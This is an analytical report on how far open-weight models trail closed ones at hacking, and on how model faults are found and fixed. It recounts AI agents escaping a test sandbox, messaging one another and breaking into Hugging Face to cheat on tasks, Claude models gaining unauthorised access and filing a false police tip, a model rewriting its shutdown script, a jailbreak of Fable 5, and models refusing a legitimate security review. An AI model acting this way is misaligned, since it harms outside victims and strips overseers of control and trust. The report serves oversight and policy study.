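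The two forecasts differ because the gap can be measured backwards or forwards, as *How far behind are open models?* points out. AISI measured backwards, using the age of the closed models that the best open model had caught up with. A hospital that wants to know how long it has to repair its systems needs the forward gap, the time until an open model catches up with today's best closed one. The two gaps are about the same if progress is steady, but the forward gap could be much longer after a jump.

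AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran the first test in July, when they examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

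Kimi K3 did worse at building exploits. The two institutes used ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The most capable models achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3 achieved it in none. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these figures compare what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

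Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, at the start of the first forecast's window, and delayed the weights by about two weeks. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported the company's results, which compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a version of Claude Fable 5 without cyber safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%, but 54.4% at turning flaws into working attacks, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra four hours helped Mythos 5 more, which suggests that GLM-5.3 was further behind on the harder tasks.

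Outside testers agreed that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. Japan's AI safety institute found that it was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result so far for an open model.

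Irregular also found a reason to doubt GLM-5.3's lead in finding flaws. Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs, and in about 80% of the successful runs it examined, code remembered from training had helped the model. A model that remembers the original code can spot a change without understanding it, but it would have no such help with a company's private code. Closed models also draw on remembered code, so this problem affects their scores too.

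Testers disagreed about whether GLM-5.3 had matched the April models. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that models with Mythos Preview's kind of ability "have now arrived", and Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, described GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview as close. But Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be before the April jump. Anthropic sells a competing model and has an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous. The two sides probably don't disagree because they tested different skills, since most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index also measure exploit building.

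The next Kimi model largely settled the question. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI treats Mythos 5 as representative of the best closed models of June, so an open model had reached at least the April level by November, at the end of the first forecast's window. A defender who relied on the slower forecast would have prepared at least four months too late.

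### Why the gap has no single value

Whether Kimi K3 caught up with Mythos Preview depends on the measure. In July, it completed the attack in The Last Ones at least once, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. But it was still far behind in average progress and number of exploits.

| Test | Open model | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
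| The Last Ones, average progress (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |
| The Last Ones, one complete success (UK AISI and CAISI) | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 3 months |
| Index of cybersecurity benchmarks (Barry) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Three harder networks (AISI) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 (weights in November) | Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

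Lyptus Research estimates from 291 tasks that open models trail closed ones by 5.7 months at hacking, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. Open models therefore seem to trail slightly more at hacking than in general ability, although the estimates are too rough to be sure.

Some errors make the gap look longer than it is. The first model to pass a given score has often been lucky, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so the lucky one is more likely to be closed. A test that allows little computing can also miss abilities that a patient attacker would find. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human about three hours when it had two million tokens, and tasks of more than ten hours when it had ten million.

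A more serious problem is that an open model can improve after its release. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every gain to further training. That training more than doubled the model's exploitation scores in about two months, and Z.ai writes that the ability grew faster than it expected. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss in 2025 found that extra training in cybersecurity barely helped, but developers can no longer rely on that result.

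*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in a large and varied set of simulated workspaces, some of them built by AI agents. A hostile government could probably train published weights further in a similar way, though an ordinary criminal gang probably could not. A test of the released version therefore underestimates the capabilities that the best-funded attackers may eventually have.

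Closed models have since improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with stronger security and no route deliberately left open. With their safeguards off, both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download a model of this ability by about July 2027.

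### Why recorded attacks are a poor guide

These tests measure what attackers could do. There are too few well-documented real attacks to compare open and closed models by counting them, and the most prominent involve closed models. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude to run an espionage campaign. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large campaign of this kind in which AI did almost all the work. Closed models also carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, though OpenAI had not intended it.

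The most prominent case involving open AI is an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026. Researchers at the security company Dream found that the attackers had used open-source AI agents, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Booz Allen mentions what seems to be the same attack and suspects Chinese actors. Neither source names the model the agents used. Attackers can run a closed model with open-source agent software, so even this case is weak evidence about open weights.

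We cannot conclude that attackers prefer closed models, because the provider's logs make misuse of a closed model much easier to discover. If a criminal runs an open model on his own machines, only his victims are likely to notice, and they may never learn which model he used.

Suppose attackers ran 100 campaigns with closed models and 100 with open ones. If providers discovered 40 of the closed-model campaigns, and investigators identified the model in four of the open-model campaigns, the public record would contain ten times as many attacks with closed models as with open ones, even though the true numbers were equal. Nobody knows the real discovery rates, so researchers can't correct the record for them.

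Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that attackers who used closed models risked exposing their methods, goals and targets in the logs, and that this risk had helped to keep them from using AI agents. GLM-5.2 removed that risk because it was the first open model that many people considered good enough for long hacking tasks. It can run privately on eight advanced chips. Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to such models, as they already sell stolen passwords. If he is right, the most careful attackers will be the first to switch to open models, and the public record will not include them.

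The bias can also mislead people who compare closed models with one another. A company that searches hard for misuse and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does not search.

Total harm is a better guide, since victims notice stolen money and broken systems whichever model the attacker used. By that measure, there was no crisis by mid-2026. Saxe's second article, *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), cites reports by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In his reading, they all found that AI had mostly improved existing methods, above all gathering information about targets and deceiving people. He notes that AI has been good at deceiving people for a few years without transforming crime. But he wrote on 1 July, before anyone could download Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lack of a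 crisis is good evidence about the weaker open models of early 2026 but much less informative about the present ones.

### What defenders gain

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in because no outside company could refuse it permission. Another case suggests that refusals of defensive work are not isolated. Andrew Ng and his colleagues wanted to check the security of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent they had written. Ng (2026) reports in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* that they tried Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and both refused. One stopped early and the other tried to hand the work to a less capable model. The team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng adds that several security officers have complained to him about such refusals.

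Refusing to help people find flaws in their own code has a security benefit, although Ng writes that he cannot think of any. Anthropic and OpenAI could not easily know whose code it was, and since anyone can download OpenWorker, an attacker could have made the same request. The refusals are a side effect of the wide safety margin that makes Fable 5 hard to jailbreak. They hinder defenders every day, while attackers can avoid them by using an open model.

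Open models may also be closer to closed ones in defensive work than in attack. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two outside evaluations in June found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. AISI, however, placed it months behind at attacking. GLM-5.3 similarly led at finding flaws and trailed at exploiting them. If this pattern is real, publishing the weights gives defenders nearly the best help available and attackers somewhat less than the best. But attackers also need to find flaws, and the pattern may be partly due to models remembering code from their training.

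Z.ai says that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software need this help most, and that developers of closed models choose too few partners. Anthropic concedes that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders. But its restricted programme, Project Glasswing, used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software without publishing any weights. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the companies may count differently, but Glasswing's results show that defenders can gain a great deal from a closed model if its developer gives them access.

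Saxe makes the most complete case that AI will favour defenders. He argues that they far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. In his view, they also have more to gain from AI, because skilled and well-funded attackers can already break into almost any organisation without it. Defenders are currently losing, which gives them a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. He would give them monitored access to the best closed models and have American companies publish stronger open ones.

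The first half of this plan does not require open weights. By Saxe's own account, monitoring had kept some attackers away from closed models, so defenders could benefit from those models while attackers mostly stayed out. Open weights removed that advantage. He still wants more open models because Chinese ones are spreading, and he fears that models under Beijing's indirect control will run commands on most of the West's servers. He considers this a greater danger than the help that American open models would give to criminals. His argument assumes that somebody will publish strong open models, and it concerns who publishes the strongest.

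### Who can use a new model faster?

Defenders may be too slow even if they have more people and computers. An attacker can use a new open model on the day it appears and needs only one unfixed flaw. GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours. A defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing and get it installed on every affected machine. Many hospitals and small firms take weeks to install an update, and some run old equipment that no longer receives updates.

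Saxe answers that defenders have so far repaired AI-discovered flaws much faster than attackers have exploited new ones. This is encouraging, but he was describing a period when defenders had the strongest models first. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to create that head start. Once Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, attackers had roughly the same ability, and defenders stayed ahead only if they could use a better model.

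Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned in August that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 had failed to take full control in any of its 41 exploit tasks. That was a fair reply in the summer, but it no longer holds now that Kimi K3's successor performs about as well as Mythos 5 on simulated networks.

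In the first months after a strong open model appears, publication therefore probably helps attackers more, because they can act at once and gain privacy that closed models never gave them. Over several years it could help defenders more, because a repaired flaw stays repaired and developers can check new software before they sell it. The harm in the first months depends largely on whether ordinary defenders can use the better closed models before open models catch up. If a hospital's security staff have to wait for approval, or meet the same refusals as Ng's team, they lose most of that four-to-seven-month lead.

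This offers little reassurance about biological weapons, because defence against them is far slower. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, which was exceptionally fast, and manufacturers then needed much longer to make enough for everyone. AISI's estimate covers only hacking, but if the gap in biology were similar, it would close before anyone could develop a vaccine, even if they knew on the first day which virus to prepare for. But a biological attacker faces obstacles that a hacker does not, such as needing a laboratory, materials and practical skill.

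Defence is slower in biology than in computer security, so a head start of a few months helps defenders much less, and a mistaken release could do more lasting harm. This makes filtering the training data most valuable in biology, where it also works better than it does for hacking.

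## How quickly are faults found, disclosed and corrected?

A fault in a model, such as a weak safeguard or a habit of ignoring restrictions, can do harm for as long as anyone uses the faulty version. How long that lasts depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault, somebody finds the cause, the public hears about it, and the developer fixes or withdraws every copy. Suppose someone who wants ransomware finds a new jailbreak for a closed model. The developer's staff may need a week to notice it in the logs and two more days to work out why the filters missed it. They can then block it for everyone in an afternoon, but they might not tell the public until a month later, or at all.

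The four intervals can overlap or occur in a different order. In the summer of 2026, a victim announced a break-in without knowing who did it, and a developer switched off a model before anyone understood what was wrong with it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

That summer, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. AI agents using these models escaped and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never planned to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

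According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for internal systems. They were looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents altered the models and datasets that the public downloads. If they had, the damage could have spread to many other organisations.

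OpenAI had at least three warnings before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after agents had crashed an internal service by overloading it, security staff discovered that the agents had also taken control of it. They rebuilt the service and closed the gap they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

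Somebody at OpenAI noticed the problem almost immediately, but the company took about eight weeks to understand how serious it was. OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July alarm did not know about the agents' messages or understand what they meant. Their repairs dealt with one flaw in one piece of software, but the agents still tended to look for other flaws.

OpenAI had a system that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because it improved its monitoring with hindsight. An alarm would also have helped only if somebody had then stopped the test, which the staff on call had decided not to do on 27 June.

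Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. On Thursday 16 July it announced that it had detected an intruder earlier that week, at most five days after the agents first got in. By Thursday it had closed the gaps, removed the intruder and replaced the stolen credentials. The attack had run over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. The company knew that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used or whether it was open or closed.

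OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. After another alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found agents taking over part of the company's research systems. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

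OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems, but the alarm came six days after the agents had finished at Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI would probably have found the connection without that announcement, because the credentials were in files it was already examining. It made the connection quickly because it had run the models itself and kept records. If the agents had used an open model on rented machines, Hugging Face might still not know whom to ask.

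### Five more weeks for the explanation

The public learned the rest in stages. On 24 July, the magazine Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was still under way. A few days later, Hugging Face published a 23-page account, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 36 days after first admitting its part. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day.

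The victim explained more, and sooner, than OpenAI, whose models had done the damage. But OpenAI had shared its preliminary findings at the start, and five weeks is not long for an investigation of this size. Only OpenAI could explain why the agents had behaved this way, because only it had all the records of their training and tests. It found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and that 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on a task, so when they could not solve one honestly, they kept looking for ways to cheat.

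OpenAI also found that this kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company therefore had the evidence in its records before the break-in, but recognised the pattern only when it reviewed them afterwards.

OpenAI acted fast once it understood what had happened. It began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July, and by 23 July it had reported that every workload using this family of models had been shut down. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which had seen little use. Finding that last version took nine days from the discovery of the link, even inside a single company.

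OpenAI now also tells staff who receive one of the most serious alarms to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the alarm of 27 June had counted as one of the most serious, this rule could have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in. The rule's value depends heavily on which behaviour triggers which level of alarm, and OpenAI is still working that out.

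### Fable 5: withdrawn in hours, repaired in weeks

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before the investigation. It had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government learned of their report. The Commerce Department's order arrived on Friday evening in a letter signed by the secretary, Howard Lutnick. Within hours Claude's website showed one of the newest models as unavailable, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. A US official confirmed the letter to reporters, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

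The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time. It had to switch the models off for everyone or risk breaking the order. A recall can therefore affect far more people than the authority that ordered it intended.

Amazon's researchers found the fault within three days of the release, even though Anthropic had tested the model for more than 1,000 hours beforehand. Finding out how serious it was took much longer, and Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon over the next two weeks. Anthropic's tests supported its earlier claim that other models could find the same software flaws. Amazon's method had also led Fable 5 to show how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could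 do the same.

These were Anthropic's own tests, and the company badly wanted this result. But others can easily check the claim, because several of the eight models were on public sale. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It applied to every user as soon as the model returned, and attackers could not keep using the old version. However, the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during coding and debugging. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so programmers still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

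### What the recall cost

Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 of the first 22 days after its release. Its users could switch to Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover, and few are likely to have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. A recall a year later would be much more expensive, because companies would have built products around the model and tested them with it. There seems to be no public estimate of what this recall cost users.

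The vetted organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend important software probably lost more from the recall. The government let some American organisations use the model again on 26 June, after two weeks, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for others at the end of the month. If Anthropic was right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the recall deprived defenders of a tool without making attackers any less capable.

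It can still make sense to withdraw a model on weak evidence, because a dangerous fault left in place could do irreversible damage, while a mistaken recall means users lose some days of work. This argument holds only if a quick review follows, since users lose more each day the model stays off. In this case, the order lasted 18 days. If the review had taken three days, users would have lost much less and the public would have been just as safe.

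### Faults that only the developer could see

Amazon could find the weakness in Fable 5 because Fable 5 was on sale. Outsiders are much less likely to notice what a company's models do in its own tests. OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to somebody else's systems, according to Fortune (2026).

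The search had missed some records. In August, Anthropic's staff found another set of tests with internet access while collecting transcripts to share with METR. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) made it public on 9 September. In all four cases, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the test to the real internet. The same outside partner had built all the tests.

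Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found no further case as serious. Nobody could run such a search for an open model, because no single organisation has all the records. But Anthropic had held the record of the January incident for about seven months without noticing it. It started looking because of a competitor's accident, and found the incident because it was preparing records for an outside organisation.

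A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a wider range of behaviour on real websites. Claude had run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a paywall or an access check, and got round limits on its web access. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the four earlier ones and said their real-world impact was minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the impact was minimal.

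On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form as if it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

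Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about it until then. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports their complaint that Anthropic had not informed them for months. The 81-day delay includes the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. The public heard two days after the police did.

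The harm was small mainly because the tip ended up as spam. A more convincing tip might have sent investigators after the wrong person, and for 81 days the police would have had no reason to suspect that it came from a machine. Some laws now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but these don't speed up detection if they start only when the developer notices the incident.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal tests, which prevents a repeat there while the suspension lasts. It is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Most of the cases involved what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI had found much the same behaviour in its own agents. A closed developer can give every customer a retrained model, but it can't be sure that the training has removed the behaviour.

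### When the faulty model is open

In tests, the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 often rewrote its shutdown script. Concordia AI reported the problem 104 days after DeepSeek had published the weights in August. DeepSeek can keep improving the guardrails on its own service, and it can train a better version and publish the new weights, but it cannot replace the copies that people have downloaded since August or find out how many are still in use.

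Many owners of those copies will want to fix this fault, because a company that runs AI agents needs to be able to switch them off. It can add its own guardrails the day it learns of the problem, without waiting for DeepSeek. People who misuse a model have no such reason to fix a weak safeguard.

OpenAI could shut down the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in because every known copy was on its own machines. But it cannot withdraw the hundreds of copies of its open model gpt-oss from which other people have removed the safeguards. OpenAI judged that such copies would add little danger, and if it was wrong, it can only warn people.

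Recalling a closed model also achieves less when an open model can produce the same results. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.7 was among the models that could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. The government could have Fable 5 withdrawn within hours, but anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 could keep using it. If those results had been dangerous, a criminal could have obtained them from Kimi K2.7 throughout the recall.

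A recall therefore protects the public only while no open model can do the same thing. Open models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking by about four to seven months. A developer that notices a dangerous fault in the first week can take away an ability that attackers cannot easily get elsewhere. If noticing takes seven months, as it did for Anthropic with the January incident, an open model of similar ability may already be available, and withdrawing the closed one will achieve much less.

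### Where the time goes

The table counts the days in each case from the date in the first column.

| Fault and starting date | Somebody noticed | Somebody knew the cause | The public heard | Fixed or withdrawn everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet, 26 May | Within days (OpenAI) | 55 days | 56 days | 64 days |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | At most 5 days (Hugging Face) | 9 days | 5 days; 10 for OpenAI's part in it | 18 days |
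| Bypass of Fable 5, 9 June | At most 3 days (Amazon) | At most 21 days | 3 days; 21 for the details | Withdrawn after 3 days, repaired after 22 |
| False tip in Philadelphia, 18 July | At most 81 days (Anthropic) | At most 83 days | 83 days | New training under way in October |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 rewrites its shutdown script, 13 August | At most 104 days (Concordia AI) | Not publicly established | 104 days | Not possible for downloaded copies |

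For the closed models, most of the delay came before the developer understood that it had a serious problem. OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in 55 days after they first accessed the internet without authorisation, and the last version was shut down nine days later. A closed developer that wants to correct faults faster would therefore gain most from noticing them sooner and taking early alarms more seriously.

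Outsiders can help find faults only in what they can observe. Amazon could test a commercially available product, and Hugging Face could watch its own servers, but neither could have read the messages that OpenAI's agents were exchanging in May. Anyone with the hardware can look for faults in an open model without permission, but that doesn't mean anyone will. Concordia, for example, examined DeepSeek's model because DeepSeek had commissioned it to do so.

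Five cases are too few to calculate a typical delay for either kind of model, and they are not a fair sample. Most of the dates for closed models come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which published detailed accounts of their own failures. A developer that never searches its records, or doesn't disclose what it finds, does not appear in the table. Accidents with open models are probably missing too, because they happen on the machines of thousands of separate users, who have no common place to report them and often don't want to.

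## Who can check a developer's safety claims?

Most of what the public knows about faults in closed models comes from the companies that built them, and outsiders can check those accounts only as far as their access allows. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by their level of access. An outside regulator typically has the least and sees only a model's input and output text. A company that uses the model also has its own logs and records of what its AI agents did, so a hospital that uses a closed model may know more about an accident than the regulator who investigates it.

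| What the outsider has | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Does the public service refuse to write ransomware? | How dangerous would the model be if its safeguards failed? |
| Prompts with safeguards off | Can the model build a working exploit? | How much further training would it take to remove the safeguards? |
| Weights | How easily can someone undo the refusal training? | Which documents taught the model a dangerous fact? |
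| Training data | Did the developer really leave out the papers on dangerous viruses? | Did staff dismiss an alarm during testing? |
| The developer's internal records | When did the company first notice a fault? | What are strangers doing with copies they downloaded? |

A developer can give outsiders some kinds of access without giving others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists training data, logs and versions without safeguards separately from the weights, and notes that outsiders can often only send the model ordinary prompts, at the developer's discretion. With an open model, outsiders can study the weights and switch off the safeguards without asking, but they can see the training data and internal records only if the developer shares them.

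How much deeper access helps an auditor depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditors' size, number of queries and access to the model's internals. More queries and a larger auditor mattered more than access for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. But access to the model's internal calculations was decisive for catching a developer who had secretly swapped in the model's answer to a different input.

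Outsiders who cannot get the weights can therefore sometimes ask for more queries instead. This works worst when they suspect the developer of manipulating the audit, which is also when they have the least reason to rely on the developer's goodwill. Goyal and colleagues used small, purpose-built models in both tasks, so the exact trade-offs may differ for a leading language model.

### Safety findings that needed the weights

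For their third task, Goyal and colleagues looked for lies in the answers of four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Auditors that had only the text and the word probabilities did much better when they could also see the last stage of the model's internal calculations. Seeing more stages added little. An outsider could not get this internal access to a closed model through an ordinary API.

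This result may not carry over to other models. More access did not always help the auditors detect kinds of lies they had not trained on. Goyal and colleagues also cite Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from open models, on which existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lies. A detector that fails on a new kind of lie in the same model may well fail on a different model.

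In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of small open models to develop a jailbreak that also worked on closed models, with varying success. It worked on most requests to GPT-3.5 and about half of those to GPT-4, but on only about 2% of those to Claude 2. This research on open models exposed a weakness in closed ones that their developers could then repair, but it also gave attackers a method.

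The clearest evidence that access to weights helps investigators comes from a closed model. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only an API did not. This kind of research therefore requires the developer to share the weights with investigators, but not to publish them. Publication lets investigators work without the developer's permission, which matters most if the developer would have refused.

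### Open weights and transparent companies

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a company transparent if it tells the public a lot about its practices. Two indexes show that publishing weights does not guarantee this.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, with one point for each. These include the sources of a company's training data, its risk tests and its rules for reporting incidents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, published the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

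| Developer | Flagship model | Transparency Index, December 2025 (of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (of 4.3) | Grade for information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | Not rated | – |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | Not rated | – |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 0.47 | D- |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 0.87 | D |
| Z.ai | Open | Not rated | 0.88 | D |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | Not rated | – |
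| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 2.66 | B+ |
| Google | Closed | 41 | 2.01 | B- |
| Amazon | Closed | 39 | Not rated | – |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 2.28 | B- |
| Mistral | Closed | 18 | 0.33 | D- |
| xAI | Closed | 14 | 0.65 | D |
| Midjourney | Closed | 14 | Not rated | – |

The labels for the 13 companies in the Transparency Index are based on their flagship models of May 2025. Some of these companies, such as Mistral, have published the weights of other models.

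On the Transparency Index, the five open developers average 50 points and the eight closed ones average 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole advantage. The other three open developers (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) average 30, and their open models are far more influential. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, partly because the index became stricter, but Meta also released Llama 4's weights without a technical report.

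The type of customer a company sells to seems to explain its score better than whether it releases its models' weights. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest-scoring companies, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason than an ordinary user to ask how the developer made it.

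The AI Safety Index ranks three closed developers first, well ahead of every open one, but two other closed developers, xAI and Mistral, are in the bottom three. Its reviewers used evidence up to 3 June 2026, so DeepSeek's grade does not reflect its new risk policy. Both indexes depend heavily on what companies publish or report about themselves, which favours those that write a lot. A low score matters less when outsiders can check for themselves, as they can with an open model's hacking skill but not with its training data.

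Open developers could most easily give outsiders more to check by disclosing more about their training data, but most do not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of the data that the open-source definition requires. David Cox of IBM argues in *Open Source Wins* that publishing the data protects against poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful material for a model to learn from. Cox has a product to sell, and publishing the data does not guarantee that anyone will find a few poisoned documents among billions, but outsiders can hardly begin to look for them without it.

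### What closed developers offer instead

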